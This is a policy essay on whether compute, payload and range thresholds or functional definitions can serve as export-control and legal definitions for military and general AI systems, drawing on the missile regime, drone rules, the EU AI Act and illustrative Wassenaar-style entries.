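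Government institutes are well placed to do this work because they can use classified knowledge of weapons and have no product to sell. The British and American test of Kimi K3 on browser flaws is a good example.

Success on such a test is more informative than failure. If a model writes a working exploit under controlled conditions, it has that ability, whatever its developer says. If it fails, the testers may have used the wrong prompt, or the developer may have hidden the ability. Test results are therefore better grounds for adding a model to a list than for exempting one. The European Commission can use them to designate models that fall below its compute threshold.

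Results of this kind are harder to turn into a published threshold that other companies can apply. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Those competitors could not have used the published version to work out how their own models compared.

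## When does a measurable threshold track military function, and when does it fail?

Compute, chip speed and test scores are indirect measures of what worries governments. The main limit on missile exports is more direct, because officials derived it from a military task. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 supplier states, applies its strictest rule to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. For these "Category I" systems, members start from a "strong presumption" of refusing the export, whatever the buyer's purpose.

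### Where 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres came from

Speier (1995), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, gives a first-hand account of the negotiations by a former Defense Department official. The passage on the numbers also appears in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from a Washington think tank. On 3 June 1983 a Defense Department working group tentatively defined a "nuclear-capable missile" by three parameters:

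| Parameter | Figure | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 500 kilograms | A specialist at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms |
| Range | 300 kilometres | Korea was the most compact region where such missiles might spread, and an army there would want its launchers well behind the front and its targets well beyond it |
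| Typical error | 10 kilometres | If missiles missed by more than this, a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city would do much less damage |

The typical error here is the radius of the circle within which half the missiles land. The regime defines a complete Category I system by payload and range alone, but entries for guidance equipment still use the typical error. The British list covers guidance sets accurate to within 3.33 percent of a missile's range, which is 10 kilometres at a range of 300 kilometres.

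A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so one advertised as carrying 800 kilograms for 250 kilometres may well carry 500 kilograms for more than 300. The regime's annex, in a version published by the South African Government, therefore tells officials to consider "the ability to trade off range and payload".

These numbers tracked a military function for two reasons. A crude nuclear bomb is heavy, so the threshold missed few missiles that could carry one. It also covered few missiles that were irrelevant to nuclear delivery. According to CSIS, the Soviet Scud was the only widely available complete missile above the threshold in 1987. Missiles of the time were too inaccurate to do much with an ordinary warhead, so a ballistic missile programme was good evidence that a state wanted nuclear weapons. The members deliberately included satellite launch rockets because a state can turn one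 into a missile.

A threshold tracks a military function if the function requires performance at or above the threshold, and if few items without the function reach it. Export limits on computer speed failed the first condition in the 1990s, when engineers said that a computer far below the limits could have designed a stealth aircraft.

Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, credits diplomacy based on the missile threshold with helping to end missile programmes in Brazil and South Africa and a joint missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. But Spector adds that outside events, such as changes of government and the collapse of the Soviet Union, contributed to nearly all these successes.

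### Chemical warheads and large drones

The first condition weakened when the members widened their aim. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several kinds of missile. Ozga (1994) points out that such warheads fit on small rockets well below both limits. From 1993 the members also agreed to presume refusal for any missile if a government judged that the buyer intended it for weapons of mass destruction. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) calls this a "more difficult and subjective assessment" than checking what a missile can do. The members added a less strict entry for missiles with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever their payload.

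Drones posed a problem for the second condition. The regime had covered them from the start, and later models far exceeded both limits. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone, can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly about 1,850 kilometres. It could carry a crude nuclear bomb, but militaries buy it for surveillance and air strikes.

Ford's State Department paper *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) argues that many such drones pose no threat of the kind the regime was meant to prevent, and that refusing to sell them leaves the market to less careful suppliers. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), experts have warned for at least 25 years that states could turn drones into cruise missiles, though RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk.

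In March 2018 the United States proposed adding speed as a third parameter, so that members would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour more leniently, unless they were cruise missiles. The regime works by consensus and some members did not agree, so the United States adopted the change on its own in July 2020. Faster craft are generally better at reaching a defended target, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how a speed threshold would affect the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

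In 2020, officials changed the speed threshold but few export decisions. The Reaper is slower than 800 kilometres per hour, so the 2020 policy already covered it. Yet a further change in 2025 opened the way to selling more than 100 of them to Saudi Arabia, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). CSIS explains that the 2020 policy left the details to the State Department's nonproliferation offices, and that the resulting process added delays and conditions.

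The State Department announced the later change on 15 September 2025, saying it would now review requests to buy drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. The regime has never covered crewed aircraft, although some fighters can carry a nuclear bomb much farther than 300 kilometres.

Reuters describes the change as a way to sidestep the regime, but the department said it would decide each case under its general arms transfer policy, which takes nonproliferation into account. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department also called the regime "an important component of U.S. national security policy". The United States changed only its own practice. It could not amend the regime's text, which still covers drones and contains both numbers.

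The new policy applies to drones but apparently not to missiles, so officials again have to decide whether a system is a drone or a missile. Under the old reading, they needed only its range and payload. Russia's Geran-2, which flies to its target and explodes, has features of both.

Ford argued more broadly that time can damage even wise standards if they rest on "fixed technological parameters". Civilian drones are an example. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* eased American controls on drones that could fly for less than an hour, because buyers could easily get them from other countries. In August the bureau raised the main threshold to three hours, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. It kept the missile regime's two numbers.

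### Four AI systems and a compute threshold

The same test can apply to a limit on training compute, such as the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The function in this case is choosing or attacking targets.

Some attack drones use a small recognition model in the last seconds of flight. The pilot picks a target, and the model keeps the drone pointed at it if jamming cuts the radio link. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet among deployed weapons with AI. Russia has used the Lancet widely in Ukraine, but reports that it can find targets by itself are less certain.

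A hypothetical model shows how little compute this takes. Suppose it needs 10 billion operations to process a picture. Training takes about three times as many, and the developer goes through 100,000 pictures 300 times:

(3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>7</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>17</sup>

That is about 11 million times less than the EU's threshold. One Nvidia H200 running at 40 percent of its peak could do it in under 40 minutes.

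Lavender is a system that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often approved a name in about 20 seconds. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) notes that Lavender is not a foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks). It probably took far fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, though no published figure confirms this.

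Maven is an American system that helps officers find and select targets. The Pentagon began it in 2017 with models that recognised objects in drone footage. According to *Newsweek*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran in 2026. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school.

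A weather model has no role in attacking anything, although armed forces also use forecasts. Google DeepMind trained its 2023 weather model, GraphCast, on 32 chips in about four weeks, which comes to at most about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A hypothetical successor trained with a thousand times as much compute would exceed the threshold.

| | Helps to choose or attack targets | Does not |
|---|---|---|
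| Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Maven, if it ran Claude as reported | The hypothetical large weather model |
| Below 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The drone's recognition model; probably Lavender, if the magazine's account is right | GraphCast |

Maven's place in the table is the least certain. Claude models of that period probably took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, but under the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> the system might belong in the bottom row. It would certainly belong there without the language model, though it would still be a targeting system.

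Compute meets neither condition here. Recognising a vehicle takes so little compute that no practical threshold could separate military models from parcel-sorting ones, and a very large model may have nothing to do with weapons. This doesn't settle whether compute is a useful first filter for the dangers American officials had in mind, namely weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

### Do commercial models carry military capability past the controls?

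Khlaaf and colleagues argue that this choice of dangers is the problem, because governments have concentrated on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected what armies already do with AI, mostly surveillance, intelligence and targeting. Compute thresholds and limits on releasing model weights follow from the concern about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They do not cover small models built for one military task, and they did not cover the foundation models that armies were trying out in 2024, since almost none had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

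They then argue that AI systems differ from one another in what they have learned. The chips and learning methods are familiar, and existing controls already cover many of them. Commercial models learn from enormous collections of text and pictures that include personal information, which someone can use to find people to watch or attack. In 2024, for example, people linked facial recognition on a pair of smart glasses to a language model, which worked out strangers' names and jobs. A US executive order restricts sales of bulk personal data to countries of concern, but it does not cover models trained on the same data.

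Khlaaf and colleagues also consider withholding a model's weights futile, because attackers can recover training data and copy the model's behaviour by asking it questions. They recommend removing personal data from training sets, extending restrictions on data to models trained on that data, and possibly keeping military systems separate from commercial ones.

The case against compute thresholds is convincing for targeting, and the two-by-two table supports it. The claim about weights is too strong. In the cited *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer of a model through its public interface. Distillation from a model's answers takes more work than copying a file and usually produces a weaker model.

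Personal data would also make a poor parameter. Training data from the open web nearly always includes some, so an entry based on it would cover ordinary chatbots and translation programs. The entry would miss a drone's recognition model, which needs no personal data. Restrictions on personal data make more sense for protecting the people in the data than for identifying military AI.

### Defining AI weapons by what they do

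Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a definition with no compute threshold. A military system would get extra oversight if it meets two criteria:

1. It depends on machine learning to work, and this brings risks such as mistaking targets, escalating a conflict unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar places.
2. Machine learning contributes to targeting, or to deciding or advising on the use of lethal force, with some autonomy and with or without human supervision.

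Some writers want to avoid terms such as "fully autonomous", which leave out most weapons now in use. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may need a person's approval on one mission and not on the next. An advisory system may never fire a weapon but still determine whom soldiers attack, because people under time pressure tend to accept its suggestions.

The new definition's first criterion excludes older automatic weapons, such as naval mines, heat-seeking missiles and Israel's Harpy, because they follow simple and predictable rules. The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, flies towards radar signals without a human choosing the target. An American definition of autonomous weapons could arguably include all three.

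These two criteria sort the four cases better than compute does. They cover the drone's recognition model and Maven, and leave out both weather models. Whether they cover Lavender depends on disputed facts. The system meets both criteria if the magazine's account is right. But if it is only a database for cross-checking records, it may not meet the first, even if officers used it to choose the same people.

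The term "advising" also needs a limit. A forecast of when the clouds will clear contributes to a commander's decision to bomb, and so does a program that translates an intercepted phone call. Drafters could require the output to name, rank or locate a target, which would include Lavender, as reported, and exclude the forecast.

The proposal is meant for armed forces testing and supervising their own weapons. They know what their systems are for, but an exporter may not. Existing military lists already cover much of the second criterion through entries for target acquisition and recognition, but only for items designed or modified for military use. A general language model has no targeting role when it leaves its developer, but acquires one when a customer connects it to intelligence reports and asks it for targets.

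### Does accuracy track function?

A system can be used for targeting even if it makes many mistakes, so an accuracy threshold can miss it. *+972 Magazine*'s sources said that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that figure and the total of 37,000 are both right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. An entry covering only systems with an error rate below 5 percent would have excluded Lavender but covered a more accurate version of it.

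Whether that result is absurd depends on the purpose of the control. Wassenaar's lists are mainly meant to keep adversaries from gaining a military advantage, and a more accurate weapon usually gives a larger one. For a government that wants to prevent unlawful killing, the inaccurate system is more dangerous, particularly if officers trust it, so one accuracy threshold cannot serve both aims.

The accuracy a weapon needs to give an army an advantage depends on the consequences of a miss. The 1983 working group could accept a 10-kilometre error because the warhead was nuclear. With a conventional warhead, the same missile would almost never have damaged its target. A poor recognition model can also be worth having if the drone that carries it is cheap. If a $500 drone hit its target once in ten attempts, an army would spend $5,000 on average to hit a vehicle worth perhaps $3 million.

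A model's accuracy also depends on where it is used. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A model could score above the threshold when the exporter tests it in one country but far below it when the customer uses it in another.

Errors can also come from outside the model. The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes included outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026, and Palantir, the company behind Maven, says no evidence shows its software was at fault. If old intelligence was to blame, a model that recognised every building correctly could still have selected the wrong target.

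Design purpose is a better guide than accuracy to whether something is a targeting system, and a product's features can show that purpose. Under the American drone rule of August 2026, exporters should check a drone against the stricter military entry if its maker added even one feature for a military customer that civilian versions would not have. Steptoe notes that even a minor feature is enough. For an AI model, further training on pictures of tanks might count as such a feature, but a general model sold unchanged to an army has none.

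### What end-use controls require

End-use controls can cover that general model because they depend on the customer and the purpose. The American drone rule combines such controls with a threshold. Civilian drones that fly for less than three hours no longer need a licence for most destinations, but the bureau applies its controls on military users to them. An exporter can therefore sell the same drone to a surveyor in most countries without a licence, but still need one if the buyer is an army in certain countries.

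The missile regime's end-use control on unlisted items, like the British one, applies once the government has warned the exporter. The government first has to discover the buyer's purpose, which buyers have reason to hide. CSIS notes that states have disguised missile projects as civilian work, such as producing farm implements or medical prosthetics.

Large drones are among the easier items to track after a sale. They are expensive, the buyers are governments, and the missile regime requires a binding promise not to pass on a Category I system without permission. American officials can also visit the customer to check how it uses the drones. An AI model is much harder to track. SIPRI notes that AI exports are almost always electronic, so customs officers cannot see them and officials may need digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers and companies do not know that they are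 exporters.

The developer may not know the end use either. Amodei was uncertain about Claude's role in the school strike, even though Claude is one of the best-known AI models and the military customer was in his company's own country. A small firm that sells a vision model through a distributor will usually know less. If it publishes the weights, it will not know who its users are, and the public-domain exemption may apply anyway. A company that runs the model on its own computers can check customers, look for suspicious requests and cut off access, but a military customer is unlikely to let a supplier read its classified requests.

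Checking where an export is going takes less knowledge than checking how it will be used. CSIS recommends that the United States presume approval of missile and drone exports to close allies and keep strict controls on exports to rivals. Its *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* explains that American guidance from January 2025 had already moved that way by allowing more flexible review for partners with strong export controls. But a list of trusted countries does not control what those countries do with the system. Vann Van Diepen, a former American official with many years of work on the missile regime, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could also be used to argue for looser rules on missiles.

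## Could a law define the AI systems it regulates without the word "AI"?

A control list can avoid the word "AI" because each entry describes one kind of item. A general AI law covers many kinds of systems, from hiring software to chatbots, so legislators usually define "AI" and then attach duties to whatever meets the definition.

### The case against the term

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that legislators should not use the word "AI" to set a law's scope. The paper, later revised to discuss the EU's 2021 draft law, derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American legal principles. American courts, for example, can strike down a statute so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett then checks whether definitions of AI meet these requirements and whether definitions based on the sources of risk do better.

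| Requirement | "AI" | A technique, such as reinforcement learning | A use, such as facial recognition | A capability, such as handling physical objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what needs no regulation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Includes everything that does | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to apply | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
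| Survives technical change | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Many definitions describe AI as machines doing what would take intelligence in a person, but experts disagree about what human intelligence is. Other definitions are based on achieving goals. These cover game-playing programs, which nobody needs to regulate, and leave out a self-driving car that fails to notice pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal.

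Schuett argues against leaving the meaning of "AI" to the courts. Courts often interpret vague words, but he says that this term is unusually vague and that judges would have to solve the problem legislators had avoided.

No single source of risk meets all six requirements, so Schuett recommends combining several, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (supervised learning is training on labelled examples). Such a rule resembles a control list entry whose conditions must all hold, so a system that fails one condition escapes it. A police force could avoid the rule by buying a system trained in some other way.

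Schuett calls the ratings subjective, and the capability ratings look generous. It is easy to tell whether a machine has a robotic arm, but much harder to tell whether a language model can help someone write an exploit.

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, go further and argue against defining robots or AI at all. They want laws to regulate behaviour wherever possible, or "verbs, not nouns". Insurance Journal (2019) describes two American laws that illustrate the difference. A computer-security statute from the 1980s protects "federal interest computers", a term that now technically includes many refrigerators. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 was aimed at the software that ticket scalpers use. Congress restricted attempts to get around the tests and other defences that ticket websites use to keep bots out, rather than defining a "scalper bot".

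Replacing a noun with a number does not always help. The proposed GUARD Act of 2026 would have American intelligence agencies assess the security risks of certain robots, which it identifies by their use of "2 or 4 articulated limbs" to move on the ground. Legs are easy to count, but a robot with six could send data abroad just as easily as one with four. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* points out that the bill would leave out six-legged robots.

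Casey and Lemley accept that some laws need definitions. They would have regulators write these, since legislators are slower to change them. Where a law doesn't need a definition, they would have officials and courts decide case by case. Export licensing needs definitions because an exporter has to know whether a file needs a licence before sending it.

### The case for a broad term

The EU's AI Act uses the term "AI system" and defines it in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, which can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may keep learning after release but does not have to.

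The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements. Most of them exclude very little, since almost all software runs on a machine, serves some objective and produces an output. Most cases therefore depend on the word "infers". The guidelines give examples on both sides:

| An AI system | Not an AI system |
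|---|---|
| A spam filter trained on labelled emails | A database search for last month's customers |
| An early medical expert system built from doctors' knowledge | A chess program that searches through moves and rates positions by a fixed formula |
| A robot arm that learns to grasp by trial and error | A program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average |
| A language model | A physics-based weather model that uses machine learning to speed up some calculations |

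These results are hard to derive from the definition. The chess program and the medical system both apply knowledge that people wrote down, and the guidelines include "search" among the AI techniques. The guidelines also exclude some systems that learn from data, because those systems only speed up or approximate established methods. Many years of use is one sign that a system is too basic to count, so a method could stop being AI merely because it has become old.

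The European Commission acknowledges that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible and says it will update its guidelines as new cases arise. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition of an AI system means.

The vague boundary does less harm than it might, because the Act imposes no duties for the "vast majority" of AI systems. The maker of a spam filter, for example, is little affected if the filter counts as AI. The duties depend mainly on how a system is used. The Act bans a few practices, regulates a list of high-risk uses, requires disclosure in some situations and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

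Schuett describes the term in the 2021 draft as an "empty shell", since lists of techniques and high-risk uses in the annexes set the real scope. The final Act moved the techniques out of the annexes but still relies on a list of uses. The term still has some value because the EU can add a new use to the list when it causes concern, without describing the technology again. The term "machine-based" also covers quantum computers and computers made of living tissue. Wassenaar's laser entry, by contrast, needed another number to cover the new fibre lasers.

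A familiar word also helps people recognize roughly what a law is about. Someone who uses a chatbot can guess that an "AI Act" may apply to the chatbot, but would not think to look under 4E091. The word "AI" can also mislead people. Schuett mentions a commentator who implied that the draft Act would apply to any use of Bayesian statistics, and warns that films encourage people to imagine AI as human-like.

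A broad term works only if the list of uses is narrow. In 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, a bill that covered any AI system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before posting a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

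### Two illustrative entries

The two entries below are invented examples in Wassenaar's format. The targeting entry is meant to keep software for choosing or attacking targets away from hostile armies. The compute entry is meant to cover general models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

> X.D.1 (illustration) "Software" capable of all of the following:
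>
> a. Receiving data from one or more sensors;
>
> b. Identifying 'military objects' in those data; and
>
> c. Selecting one or more of those objects for attack.
>
> Technical Note: 'Military objects' are members of armed forces, armoured vehicles, artillery, warships, combat aircraft and military radars.

> X.E.1 (illustration) 'Learned parameters' that took 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations to produce.
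>
> Technical Notes: 1. 'Learned parameters' are numbers that a computer sets by adjusting them repeatedly to improve a program's outputs. 2. The operation count includes every arithmetic operation used in the adjustment, at any bit length.

The words "capable of" follow a United Nations text on autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "that can identify, select, and engage a target", without mentioning AI. At the group's last session in 2026, the chair said that the wording depends on what a system is capable of, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted tests based on a system's design purpose or primary function. The text is not law. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*,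 reports that states agreed in November only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

"Learned parameters" are a model's weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security has described as "numerical parameters". The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> because most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the American figure of 10<sup>26</sup>.

Six hypothetical products test the entries:

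- A hand-coded target tracker looks for hot, tank-sized shapes in a thermal image and aims at the nearest, following rules that a programmer wrote.
- A hospital triage classifier, trained on old patient records, reads heart rate and blood pressure and ranks emergency patients by urgency.
- A frontier language model, meaning one of the most advanced, took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and can interpret photographs.
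- A large weather model took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
- A small drone-guidance model took 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. It keeps a drone pointed at a vehicle that the pilot has picked.
- A split product comes in parts. To escape the targeting entry, a company sells one program that finds military vehicles and another that chooses among them. To escape the compute entry, it replaces one large model with ten specialised ones that work together, each trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

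| Product | Does the targeting entry cover it? | Does the compute entry cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded target tracker | Yes, correctly | No, correctly |
| Hospital triage classifier | No, correctly | No, correctly |
| Frontier language model | Yes (over-inclusion) | Yes, correctly |
| Large weather model | No, correctly | Yes (over-inclusion) |
| Small drone-guidance model | No (under-inclusion) | No, correctly |
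| Split product | No (under-inclusion) | No (under-inclusion) |

The targeting entry is right about three products and the compute entry about four.

Leaving out the word "AI" helps a law cover the hand-coded tracker. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would exclude the tracker from the extra oversight they propose because it does not depend on machine learning. But an export control is meant to deny an army the ability to hit targets, and the tracker provides that ability whether or not it uses machine learning.

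The words "capable of" would make the entry treat nearly every general model that reads pictures as targeting software. If someone shows a language model of this kind a photograph of a military column and asks which vehicle to strike first, it can answer, unless its developer has trained it to refuse. The United Nations wording avoids this problem because it covers a capable system only if a weapon is part of it, but an entry for software alone has no such limit.

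The definition does not cover the drone-guidance model because the pilot selects the target. The United Nations text appears to have a similar exception for a "specific group of targets" that military personnel have identified, such as a particular formation. Such an exception makes sense if the aim is to keep humans responsible for choosing whom to attack. But an army buys this model to hit targets despite jamming, which it does regardless of who chose the target.

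The EU definition would classify some of these products differently. It would cover the triage classifier and the language model. It would probably cover the weather model if learned parameters replaced the physics, but not if they only sped up parts of a physics-based model, even if both versions gave the same forecasts. The Act would not apply to the tracker or the drone model, whether or not they met the definition, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

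### What it costs to repair them

One round of repairs corrects all the errors in the table.

> X.D.1 (illustration, repaired) "Software" "specially designed" or modified for any of the following:
>
> a. Identifying 'military objects' in data from sensors and selecting one or more of them for attack;
>
> b. Keeping a weapon, or a vehicle used as a weapon, directed at an object that a person has selected; or
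>
> c. Performing part of a function described in a. or b. in combination with other "software".

> X.E.1 (illustration, repaired) 'Learned parameters' that took 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations to produce, counting together all those supplied for use in one product.
>
> Note: X.E.1 does not apply to 'learned parameters' limited to forecasting the atmosphere or ocean.

The technical notes stay the same. The rules against splitting must be in the main text because Wassenaar's drafting guidelines don't allow a note to widen an entry.

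Both entries now classify all six products correctly, but the repairs were written to fit those products and cause problems with others.

An army could buy the general language model unchanged and use it to choose targets. The first version of the targeting entry covered that sale, but the repaired version does not, so only an end-use control could stop it. Exporters would also have to deal with states applying "specially designed" differently. Sub-entry c. might even cover a routine that converts map coordinates if a programmer wrote it for a gunsight.

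The repaired targeting entry also adds little to the military lists, which already cover software specially designed for targeting equipment. A new entry might make it clearer that drone-guidance models need a licence, but governments could provide much of that clarity by publishing guidance, as Brockmann recommends.

The compute entry now covers some products it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. Suppose a company sells a speech transcriber and a translation program as one product, and each took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Together they reach 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and need a licence, though neither needed one before. A firm that combines models from several suppliers would need training figures that the suppliers may keep secret. A company could also avoid the rule by selling its ten specialised models as separate products and letting the buyer connect them.

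The weather exemption is also imperfect, because a wind forecast can help someone plan a chemical attack. Other large scientific models would need their own exemptions, and the notes could grow as they did for thermal cameras.

California's legislators tried other fixes in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares two versions of the bill. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second condition extended the definition to efficient models. In the final version, legislators chose to guard against over-inclusion instead of under-inclusion. They required both 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a training cost above $100 million, which excluded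 models that became cheap to train.

Bullock and colleagues also describe an approach in which a statute can state the concern in general terms and a regulator can write and update the technical test. President Biden's 2023 order on AI did roughly this. It described models that could pose serious risks, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, and directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. A compute threshold applied until the department did so. The Center for Data Innovation now wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it over time. Legislators would not have to rewrite a number every year, but developers would have to follow a changing definition.

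### Which duties suit this kind of definition?

Entries like these suit licensing and reporting. Both duties fall on an exporter or developer who has the technical facts and who, before a shipment or a large training run, needs a clear answer on whether an entry applies. Entries that cover too much are tolerable if officials can quickly grant a licence, or read a short report and take no action.

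Entries like these do not suit rules against discrimination. Neither entry covers the triage classifier, yet it could wrongly rank patients from one ethnic group as less urgent if their old records were incomplete. The harm depends on the data, the patients and how the hospital uses the ranking, not on training compute. A paper scoring system could cause the same harm, so a ban on discrimination should apply to the hospital's decision however staff reach it. A law that sets detailed duties to test software for bias needs to describe how the software is used, as the EU's Act does for emergency triage.

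A duty of transparency to users is also a poor fit. A person can mistake a customer-service chatbot for a human whether it runs on a language model or on a script with no learned parameters, so the duty to correct that mistake should depend on the conversation rather than the technology behind it. The notice also needs a word that people know, as in "You are talking to an AI," because "this product contains learned parameters" would not help a customer.

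### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a law define which companies it covers, instead of which models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems.

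They compare these firms to banks. Regulators can approve each medicine separately because what its maker does after it leaves the factory seldom makes it more dangerous. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it is badly managed. They argue that AI systems are more like financial products because their safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company.

This approach avoids several problems of counting operations. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a compute rule has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. It must also specify when a modified model becomes a new one, and what to count if a model keeps learning after release. Under a rule for developers, a company could report at regular intervals on new dangerous abilities in any of its systems, without having to decide which systems count as new models.

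A rule for developers can also cover dangers that do not come from a particular model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Splitting the product into ten specialised models would not help the company avoid the rule, because all ten would still belong to it.

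A company could still divide its spending among subsidiaries so that each stays under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. With so few companies near the threshold, an attempt to evade it would also be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text still uses the word "AI" and refers to abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a kind of comparison that Schuett criticises. The vagueness matters less here, since few companies spend close to $1 billion on work that might qualify. Legislators could also remove the vagueness by counting only spending on the computing used to produce learned parameters, which is close to an alternative that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. At an assumed $2 per hour for an Nvidia H200 running at 40 percent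 of its peak, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule would cover a company whether it used them all in one training run or spread them over a hundred.

The main weakness of this rule is that it covers too little. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller developers, and that they have no very good answer for that case. They also set aside specialised systems such as image classifiers. Of the six products, their rule would cover the language model, through its developer, and the weather model only if a large enough company had made it. It would not cover a small defence firm that makes drone-guidance software. The rule is also a poor basis for export licensing, because a model file can be equally useful to a foreign army whatever the size of the company that trained it.

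The approach is more convincing for duties such as reporting, protecting secrets and managing risk. California and New York already combine compute with revenue in their AI laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest another combination as an intermediate step. Under it, training one model above a compute threshold would bring all of a company's risky activities under the rules.

American officials are also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. Under the design Lawfare describes, its rules would legally bind every developer of frontier models. Members could appeal against its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Someone would still have to define a frontier developer, and could do so by spending, compute or both.

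## Could states agree on such a list, keep it current and enforce it?

An entry for AI models on the Wassenaar lists would go through the same yearly process as an entry for lasers or cameras. Member states submit proposals early in the year, and an Experts Group examines them over several meetings. The plenary, where all 42 states meet, adopts the agreed changes in December. Each government then has to write them into its own law.

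### From proposal to law

The most recent full round took almost two years.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Members submit proposals and the Experts Group examines them | During 2025 |
| The plenary adopts the changes | 3–4 December 2025 |
| The European Commission announces a new EU list | 14 September 2026 |
| The European Parliament and the Council can object | The following two months |
| The EU list takes effect | 20 November 2026 |
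| The British list takes effect | Due on 1 December 2026 |

The British date comes from Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a repost of a government notice. The EU's earlier rounds followed much the same schedule. The European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024) reports that the Commission adopted the regimes' 2023 decisions in September 2024, and the new list appeared that November.

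If a member submitted a proposal in February 2025 and all members agreed to it that year, it became EU law 21 months later. Contested proposals take longer. The members needed two years to settle the thermal camera entry and four to fix the one on intrusion software.

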